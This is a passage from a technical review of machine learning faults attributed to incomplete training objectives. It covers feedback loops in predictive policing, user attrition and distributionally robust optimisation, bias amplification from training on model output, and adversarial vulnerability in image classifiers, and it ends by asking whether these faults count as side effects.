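Suppose a is 11% and b is 10%. A department that wanted to patrol in proportion to crime would send 11 patrols in every 21 to A, or 52.4%. But if p is 52.4%, the formula gives 54.8%, so A's share of the new records is larger than its share of the old ones, and p rises. This happens at every value of p between 0 and 1, because the number of recorded incidents depends on both the crime rate and the number of patrols, but the software treats it as depending only on the crime rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that p tends to 1, so the district with slightly more crime eventually gets every patrol.

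If the two rates are equal, chance early on determines the long-run split. In an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so the department is as likely to end up near 90:10 as near 50:50.

With nearly equal rates, the drift towards 1 is extremely slow. Ignoring chance fluctuations, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour takes about 2.9 million patrols to reach two-thirds A balls. Over any realistic period, the starting records matter more than this drift. If they held 200 incidents for B and 100 for A, B's count would have to grow about a thousandfold before A caught up, although A has more crime. For a real department, the more likely danger is that an old distortion persists and the new records seem to confirm it.

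The department can correct for this bias by dividing each district's recorded incidents by its share of patrols. If 80 of 100 patrols go to A, the department can expect to record 8.8 incidents there and 2 in B, so A accounts for 81% of the new records. Dividing by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 11 and 10, the correct ratio. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect in the urn by discarding some discoveries. An incident in A adds a ball only with probability 1 − p, and an incident in B only with probability p. The chances of adding a ball become p(1 − p)a for A and p(1 − p)b for B. The common factor cancels, so A's share settles at a/(a + b), or 52.4%.

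This correction changes only what goes into the software, so a department could apply it without access to the code. The department would need a log of where patrols went, and it must keep sending some patrols to every district. The correction can't account for officers who record the same behaviour more often in one district than in the other, because the model treats the rate they record as the true rate. In this model, adding residents' reports of incidents weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it.

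The evidence comes from theorems about the urn and from simulations that used Oakland data and PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. It shows that the loop follows from how the software uses its records but doesn't measure how far any city's patrols drifted.

### Users who leave

A system can also lose data about people it serves badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Speakers with those accents contribute little to the average loss because there are few of them. If the errors drive some of them away, the group contributes even less to the next round of training.

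In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes according to

users next round = users now × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of new arrivals.

One of their examples amounts to a service that must choose a single setting for everyone. One group prefers −1, the other prefers +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from their preference. The average preference minimizes the average loss. When the groups are equal in size, that setting is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay each round is e^(−loss), this fair state is unstable, because a small imbalance grows by about 10% a round. The table starts from a split of 55% to 45%, with 1,740 users in the larger group and 1,424 in the smaller, and adds 1,000 new users to each group every round.

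| Round | Larger group's share of users | Loss in the larger group | Loss in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.56 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 77% | 0.22 | 2.35 |
| 30 | 88% | 0.06 | 3.11 |

The service finds the exact minimum of the average loss in every round, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. This makes it one of the clearest cases for the 2021 claim about cause. But the outcome also depends on how users behave. If 14% of them stayed at a loss of 1, rather than 37%, the fair state would be stable, because most of the data would come from new users, who arrive in equal numbers.

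Hashimoto and colleagues propose a different objective, *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the actual users, whose distribution is P. DRO minimises the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of those users:

R_DRO(θ) = the largest value of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] over all Q with E_P[(Q/P − 1)²] ≤ r

Here Z is a user's data, Q is the reweighted distribution, and Q/P is the weight it gives each user relative to P. The limit r stops Q from putting all its weight on a few people. If α is the share of the smallest group the developers want to protect, they can set r = (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a group of 20%. R_DRO is then at least as large as the average loss of any group of that size or larger, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on every such group's loss, and the developers don't need to know who belongs to which group.

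In practice, they can choose a threshold η and minimise the average of

[max(0, ℓ − η)]²

Examples with a loss below η don't count, and those far above it count heavily. With η = 0.95, a loss of 1.45 counts four times as much as a loss of 1.20.

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with two groups that a classifier initially served equally well. Under ordinary training, chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and in most runs the classifier's accuracy on that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

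In a second test, the researchers trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, varying the proportions of African American and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets in one of the two dialects with a system's help, then say how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. Among workers typing in the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with slight decreases for the majority dialect. The researchers did not observe users leaving a service over time, and they assigned workers a dialect rather than choosing workers who spoke it.

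Hashimoto and colleagues consider DRO unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the group that has suffered discrimination. They also point out a conflict with security, because an attacker can plant high-loss examples that look like a badly served minority. DRO gives these examples extra weight, whereas methods that discard outliers protect against them.

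### Models that learn from model output

In both loops above, the system influences whom or what its developers observe. A loop can also form when a system's own outputs become training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, mention that Google researchers worried about this happening with online translations and began watermarking their system's output so they could avoid training on it.

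Taori and Hashimoto analyse an image tagger. In each round, people label m new pictures, the current model labels k more, and the developers retrain on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most that training can add to the bias already in its data. The two researchers prove that the model's bias never exceeds the bias in the human labels by more than

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

Let h be the share of labels that people supply, with the model supplying the rest, and let e be the model's excess bias in the long run. The training data then carry an excess of (1 − h)e, and training adds at most δ, so e ≤ (1 − h)e + δ, which simplifies to e ≤ δ/h. The excess is at most 2δ if people supply half the labels and at most 5δ if they supply a fifth. If people supply no new labels, the excess has no limit.

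The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow with the data set, that human labellers don't change, and that the model doesn't affect which pictures people take. The last assumption fails in the urn model, because the patrols determine which incidents anyone sees.

The size of δ depends largely on how the model turns probabilities into labels. Sampling labels according to their probabilities roughly reproduces the proportions in the data, while always choosing the likelier label can make δ large, as in the earlier cooking example. Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure *consistently calibrated* if its δ is small, though the version of their paper published in 2023 calls this property "uniform faithfulness".

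In simulations using a set of small images, half of them of dogs, the share the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved over the same period because the data set was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

The imSitu photographs, which Zhao and colleagues had used to study gender bias, gave a very different result. Among activities in which 60 to 80% of the people were women, women made up 70% overall, but the first model predicted 90%. This gap, δ, is already 20 points, so the theoretical limit is above 100% and rules nothing out. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women in 97% of cases when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and in 95% when it supplied half. For activities with more men, the predictions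 shifted further toward men.

Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences and fed its completions back into the training data. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model sampled its words, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was above the estimated limit. Toxic language stayed level with sampling and fell by about three points with the search, because the search produced less toxic text than the data contained. A feedback loop amplifies whatever bias the model adds, which can reduce harm as well as increase it.

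Training the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, made the search behave more like sampling and cut the final number of quotation marks to 0.8. But the model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how poorly it predicts each word, rose from 32 to 599.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated a harsher case in which each image generator learns from the previous generator's pictures. Rare kinds of picture become rarer with each generation, and the output converges on the majority. When they also trained each classifier on its predecessor's labels, accuracy on a collection of celebrity faces fell by 15%, and the minority group vanished from the data. They found harm even when the starting data were unbiased, and also when only the labels came from earlier models.

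Wyllie and colleagues propose selecting training batches in which every combination of group and label is properly represented, which reduced unfairness in their simulations. Unlike distributionally robust optimization (DRO), this method requires a classifier or a person to identify each example's group. They prefer it for that reason, because DRO may protect some other set of badly served people instead of those groups.

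*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) retrains image generators and classifiers together on several standard datasets and offers a conjecture, without proof, about how bias changes.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) simulates this feedback in language models and, unlike many such simulations, includes a control group trained repeatedly on human text. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. In each later round, the model wrote new biographies and then trained on them. In one version of the experiment, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, and in another it wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples.

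To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between two professions for each real biography in a test set. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession, then combined the differences into one gap, in percentage points.

| Training text after round 0 | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's continuations of real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
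| Whole biographies by the model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

All three rows use the same training loss, so the extra bias in the first row comes from the synthetic text. When choosing between "nurse" and "physician", the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at round 0 and 43 points less often by round 5. The gap shrank for some other professions, including rappers, for whom it fell from 15 points to 5.

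Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before a model's general abilities deteriorate. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while the score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed. In later rounds that score fell from 42% to 32%, but it also fell to 35% with human text, so most of the loss seems to come from repeated training. When the model wrote whole biographies, its score dropped to 25%, about the level of guessing, and the gap returned to roughly where it began, but a small gap in such a model doesn't show that it is fair. The gap also jumped by more than four points between some consecutive rounds, and the experiment covers only one small model and one data set.

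*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed gender bias through three generations of synthetic instructions written by Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and compared four ways of reducing the bias. The measures of bias diverged, so a developer who relied on only one could misjudge whether a fix had worked.

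## Why an incomplete objective makes a system easier to attack

The feedback loops in the previous section distort a system's data unintentionally, but an opponent can also deliberately choose inputs to make the system fail. Ordinary training gives these inputs almost no weight because it averages over examples that rarely include them. Most research on this problem uses image classifiers, where researchers can alter a picture slightly, confirm that people still see the same object, and count how often the classifier changes its answer.

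### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training usually aims for a low *expected loss*, the average over examples from the same source as the training data:

E[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, contrast this with a *worst-case loss*, which they call the expected adversarial loss:

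E[the largest value of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) over all δ in Δ]

The set Δ contains the changes an opponent may make, such as changing each colour value in a picture by up to 3%. For each example, the formula takes the allowed change that does the most damage, then averages that damage across examples.

An attacker is allowed to leave the input unchanged, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the ordinary loss. It can be far higher, even for a classifier that labels every picture in the dataset correctly. The ordinary loss doesn't measure this difference, so on its own it is an incomplete objective for designers who care about attackers.

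### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For one input the total is 0.5. An opponent who lowers every input value by 0.1 changes the total by

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

so it falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes "no".

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each value randomly goes up or down by 0.1, the total typically moves by only about 0.03 (√1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1). A developer who tested the classifier with random noise would therefore think it was very stable.

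This kind of vulnerability comes from spreading a decision over many weak signals. If the weights are w₁ to wₙ and each input changes by at most ε, the opponent can move the total by up to ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), while random changes typically move it by ε × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). A classifier that used a single input with a weight of 0.316 would be as sensitive to random noise as the one with 1,000 small weights, but the opponent could move its total by only 0.03.

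Tsipras and colleagues built a model in which ordinary training rewards this. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

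If an opponent shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 towards the wrong label, the centre of their average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on that average is almost always wrong. The shift is tiny for a feature that normally varies by 1 in either direction. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the same shift can't reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
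|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

A developer who compared these classifiers on a held-out test would choose the average.

No classifier in this model can have both advantages. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier gets a share e of ordinary inputs wrong, its accuracy against this opponent is at most 19e. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore reach at most 19% against the opponent, and one with 96% can reach at most 76%. The limit applies no matter how much data the developers collect.

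Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the choice of loss affects how well a support vector machine withstands attack when the weak features are slightly more informative (η of at least 4/√d). Minimising the ordinary expected loss gives a classifier with more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% accuracy against the opponent. Minimising the worst-case loss gives 95% on both. Since the data and type of classifier are the same, the whole difference comes from the loss. This is the most direct support for the claim that an incomplete objective makes a system easier to attack, although it concerns linear classifiers and artificial data.

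In this model, the objective omits robustness, which gets worse as the score improves. But robustness doesn't always compete with accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar artificial task in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust. Standard losses still lead to a fragile one. The objective in that task doesn't determine which of the accurate classifiers is learned, and adding the worst-case term would not reduce accuracy.

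For real photographs, there seems to be at least some conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The classifiers differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself made them less robust.

Tsipras and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data. They used *adversarial training*, the usual way of minimising the worst-case loss, in which developers repeatedly find harmful changes to the training inputs and adjust the model to classify the changed inputs correctly. This improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it with larger training sets.

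### Measuring vulnerability

A test has to limit how much an opponent may change an input, because otherwise the opponent could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. Researchers usually define this limit with a number ε and a way of measuring distance. Under the maximum measure, written ℓ∞, no value may change by more than ε. A common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale computers use for each colour value. Under the Euclidean measure, written ℓ₂, the squares of the changes may add up to at most ε², so an opponent can make a few large changes or many small ones.

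Results under different limits on the attacker are not comparable. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per picture. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, more than three times the limit of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. Other systems need a different kind of limit, such as the rules of the game for a Go-playing system.

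*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after the most harmful allowed change. Testers can't try every change, so they search for one that makes the classifier fail and count the input as correct if they find none. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better search could find failures the first one missed. Mathematical proofs can sometimes guarantee a minimum.

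For the same reason, a good test is tailored to the defence. Most searches for harmful inputs rely on how the classifier's score responds to small changes in the input. Some defences make these responses misleading without removing the harmful inputs. A standard search then fails and the classifier looks robust, but a tester who accounts for the defence may still find those inputs. Tsipras and colleagues report that later work showed many proposed training methods were ineffective.

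Switching from one standard attack to another can lower a classifier's measured robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured one classifier's robust accuracy at 14.35% with a common attack and 12.37% with AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness because it doesn't adapt to each defence.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 61.6% under the 8/255 limit, so it got nearly four in ten pictures wrong under attack. They were comparing kinds of vulnerability, not trying to set a record, so other classifiers may do better.

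### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are artificial. Ilyas and colleagues looked for their counterparts in real pictures. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With labels of +1 and −1 and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

E[y × f(x)] > 0

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is *robust* if it still tends to agree after the opponent makes the most harmful allowed change, and *non-robust* if it is useful but fails this condition.

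A feature can be non-robust because it varies on a small scale. Suppose one feature is centred at +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, independent feature is centred at +0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, and the most accurate classifier uses the total x₁ + 10x₂, which averages 2 for the positive class. Lowering x₁ by 0.2 reduces that average to 1.8, but lowering x₂ by 0.2 reduces it to zero. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed data. They trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the measure of distance people use to judge whether a change is small and the one that follows from the spread of the data. Ordinary training uses only the second, although the people who want the classifier have the first in mind.

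To see whether such features matter in practice, the researchers built two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the *robust data set*, they used an adversarially trained classifier. For each training picture, they adjusted a different, randomly chosen picture until it produced the same response in the classifier's last internal layer as the original did, then gave it the original's label. Features the classifier ignored should then have had no consistent link to the label. They built the *non-robust data set* in the same way, using an ordinary classifier.

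They then trained new classifiers on these sets with the ordinary loss and tested them on CIFAR-10 images, both unmodified and altered by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.25 or 0.5.

| Training | No change | Change up to 0.25 | Change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust data set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
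| Ordinary, on the robust data set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The last row shows that developers can gain some robustness by changing the data without changing the loss. But an adversarially trained classifier determined what those data contained, so the worst-case loss still influenced the result indirectly.

The gain also shrinks under stricter tests. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 8/255 limit, ordinary training on the robust data set gave only 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% from adversarial training. They found that the robust data set still contained non-robust features. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack with half that limit on their own robust data and measured a robust accuracy of about 3.5%.

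Ilyas and colleagues used deliberately mislabelled pictures to test whether non-robust features are enough to recognise objects. They slightly changed each training picture so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always used the class after the original one on the list, so every picture that looked like a dog had the same wrong label.

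They trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Mislabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Mislabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifiers did far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common classes, although almost every label in their training data looked wrong to a person. They must have learned from the small changes, and what they learned also applied to unaltered photographs. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that learned from the visible shapes would have labelled real dogs with the next class on the list, and its accuracy would have been close to zero.

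So an ordinary classifier can rely on patterns people can't see and still do what its objective rewards, because the patterns predict the label and the ordinary loss doesn't penalise their fragility. This may also explain why a change that fools one classifier often fools others, since independently trained classifiers can learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the pictures mislabelled by a fixed rule. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by changes made to fool the original classifier.

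Li and colleagues question whether these patterns should be called features. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust CIFAR-10 data with three other objectives that don't use labels: matching two versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing noise. They tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to a network trained on normal pictures. The lowest score across all four objectives was 0.79 for the robust data and 0.31 for the non-robust data. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular way of learning.

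This disagreement matters less for the question of cause than it might seem. Li and colleagues also found that harmful changes transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained with different objectives. The training objective therefore influenced a network's particular weaknesses more than its architecture did. But none of the four objectives includes a worst-case term, and switching between them didn't produce a reliably robust classifier, even with the robust data.

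Some harmful changes don't use a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a counterexample by another researcher. Crawford and colleagues call these changes *adversarial bugs* and use random seeds to identify them. They alter a picture until one trained network misclassifies it, then test it on four copies that differ only in their seed. If the copies also respond as though the picture belonged to another class, the change has probably altered a pattern in the data. If the change hardly affects them, it has exploited a quirk of the first network.

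The two kinds also respond differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. Ordinary harmful changes still produced the wrong label about 95% of the time after these alterations. When the researchers deliberately made changes that didn't transfer to the copies, the same alterations returned about 86% of the pictures to their correct label. Bugs were common when the allowed change was very small, but predictive patterns became dominant as the limit increased.

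An auditor can therefore also use the earlier comparison of seeds to study attacks. The two kinds of weakness may need different repairs. Crawford and colleagues found that *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, protected specifically against bugs, even though it doesn't train on altered pictures. Adversarial training protected against both kinds. The researchers warn that real cases probably lie on a spectrum, and that their method assumes copies of a model trained with different seeds learn similar boundaries between classes.

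### Vulnerability from crowded networks

*Superposition* offers a rival account, based on how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features in directions at right angles to one another, and then changing one has no effect on the rest. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap. The price is *interference*. When feature i is present with strength aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j becomes

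aⱼ + the sum over all other features of aᵢ × (overlap of i and j)

Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. A normal input contains three of them at full strength, which adds 0.3 to the reading of feature j, and the network can learn to ignore an amount that small. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if feature j itself were fully present. The arithmetic is the same as for the classifier with 1,000 small weights, but here the weak connections are a by-product of how the network stores features and needn't reflect any real link in the data.

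Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Rarer features encourage more superposition, so they trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature appeared, from 100% of inputs down to 10%. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip where networks stored features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

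Gorton and Lewis also reversed the experiment. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap in ordinary networks was about twice that in robust ones. But the robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. They suspect the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Nobody can list all the features such a network represents, so they trained *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a network's activity as a combination of a few separate patterns. The approximations were more accurate for robust versions of ResNet18 than for the ordinary version, which suggests that the robust versions have less superposition. In the network's last stage, normal pictures activated 126 patterns on average and altered pictures activated 351, although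 pictures altered by a weaker method activated only 128. Gorton and Lewis can't adjust superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much it contributes to the network's vulnerability.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which the correct answer is known even after an attacker has changed the input. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to pass the input through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

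The researchers used the overlaps to calculate which changes should do the most damage. A standard search found very similar changes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated changes score about 0. When the researchers widened the bottleneck until every class had its own dimension, no attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts at each tested size of change. They used the same ordinary training loss throughout.

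Overlaps also affected how well attacks transferred. When the input values were independent, networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on a second network. When they were strongly correlated, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The pattern is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck before the last layer of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and compared the effects of successful attacks with the effects predicted from the overlaps. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so giving every class its own dimension didn't make a real classifier safe. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, had a similar effect to a bottleneck.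 Strengthening it made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A developer who adds weight decay for other reasons may unknowingly increase this kind of interference.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability also has other causes. Their image experiments mainly explain the form attacks take, and provide less evidence about how often they succeed.

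Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 features labelled robust and multiplied by 6, and 70 labelled non-robust and multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at each of four levels of rarity, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels.

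The set-up partly explains why the result is tidy. "Non-robust" here means weak, and an error on a weak feature adds about 900 times less to the loss than a proportionate error on a strong one. We would therefore expect a network to drop the weak features when it is under pressure to drop something. Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it in a network that classifies real pictures.

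### How much of the vulnerability comes from the objective

These experiments changed different parts of the system and kept others fixed, so together they help to separate the causes.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The loss, in the proof by Tsipras and colleagues | Data and type of classifier | Accuracy against the opponent rises from below 1% to 95% |
| Training pictures, in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary loss | Robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5 rises from 0% to 22% |
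| How rare the features are, in the small networks of Gorton and Lewis | Ordinary loss and network size | Vulnerability generally increases as features become rarer |
| Width of the bottleneck, in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues | Ordinary loss and task | Attacks stop succeeding once every class has its own dimension |

The bottleneck experiment is the clearest evidence against blaming the objective alone, since widening the network removed the vulnerability with the same loss function. But the task contains no fragile patterns. Every input value is real evidence for one class, and any change that reversed the wide network's answer also changed the correct answer. By contrast, the linear classifier in the proof by Tsipras and colleagues has no hidden layer in which to crowd features together, and it is vulnerable because the data contain useful but fragile signals. Crowded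 features and fragile signals can therefore each make a network vulnerable, and a network trained on real pictures probably has both problems.

The worst-case loss would penalise both. Gorton and Lewis similarly say that ordinary training keeps interference low on average, while adversarial training keeps it low in the worst case. So the superposition account explains how a network becomes vulnerable, and the gap in the objective explains why ordinary training does so little to prevent it.

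Other explanations put less weight on the objective. Ilyas and colleagues review a theory that, with thousands of input values, almost every input lies close to a boundary between classes, so no classifier could be robust. They reply that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard data. They also discuss a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values. In that case, completing the objective would help only if developers also collected more data.

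On CIFAR-10, replacing the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss raised robust accuracy from 0% to 70.9% at a limit of 0.5. But in Leino and colleagues' experiments on bias, changing the loss made little difference if the learning algorithm stayed the same. The claim that these faults "may occur when" an objective is incomplete therefore has stronger support for attacks than for bias. The adversarially trained classifier was right on 90.8% of unaltered pictures, so small changes still lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Its objective already covered changes of that size, so a missing worst-case term can't explain the remaining failures.

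A worst-case term also completes the objective only for the changes in Δ. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and smooth distortions as alternatives to small changes in colour values, and say that the right choice depends on the application. Designers must choose in advance which changes to guard against, and an opponent can look for others. The gaps are harder to list in language models, because developers train these models for several goals at once and some inputs fall between those goals.

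## Deciding whether these outcomes are side effects

Not every fault caused by an incomplete objective is a side effect. In 2021, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar suggested that amplified bias and adversarial vulnerability "can be treated as" serious side effects, extending a term they normally used for things like a robot dirtying a rug. Whether these outcomes fit the term depends on its definition, and researchers have used more than one.

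### Two definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design went wrong, and attributes side effects to one kind of wrong objective. The designer rewards success at a task but leaves the rest of the environment out of the objective, so the system is not penalized for damaging it. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water in its path.

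Under this definition, a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", because the system is doing what the designer asked. If more data or better learning would remove the harm, its cause belongs in a different category of their scheme.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* defines negative side effects more broadly, as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended effects when the agent operates in the open world. An agent is a system that chooses actions, and the open world is any setting its designers could not fully describe in advance. An effect can count as a side effect whether or not the objective is wrong. In their later technical paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues use a narrower wording, "undesirable, unmodeled effects of agent actions on the environment", where "unmodeled"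 means that the agent's description of its task leaves the effect out.

### Seven properties

The 2021 survey describes side effects using seven properties meant to help designers choose a remedy. The table applies these properties to amplified bias and adversarial vulnerability, using findings from experiments on each.

| Property | What it records | Amplified bias | Adversarial vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
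| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | From a wrong photo label to a missed place in a care programme | From a wrong photo label to a car misreading a stop sign |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effect | Developers can correct a label, but not always a missed treatment or data that later systems have learned from | Retraining can reduce the weakness, but damage from an attack may be permanent |
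| Avoidability | Whether the agent can do its task without the effect | Often avoidable, sometimes at a small cost in accuracy | Partly avoidable, with some loss of ordinary accuracy |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Varies by task: 46% of the activities in one photo collection showed it | Failures can be rare on ordinary inputs and almost certain on chosen ones |
| Stochasticity | Certain or only probable under given conditions | Hard to predict for one person, measurable as a rate over many | A fixed classifier makes the same error each time it receives the same altered input |
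| Observability | Whether the agent can detect the effect or its triggers | Not visible in one output; auditors need data on groups | Hidden until someone searches for harmful inputs |
| Exclusivity | Whether the effect prevents the agent from finishing its task | Usually not, since accuracy can stay high | Not on ordinary inputs, but an attack can make the task fail |

Every row has an answer, but the answers in the vulnerability column don't all describe the vulnerability itself. Those for severity and exclusivity describe what happens when someone exploits it. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited has no effect on the world to rate as mild or severe.

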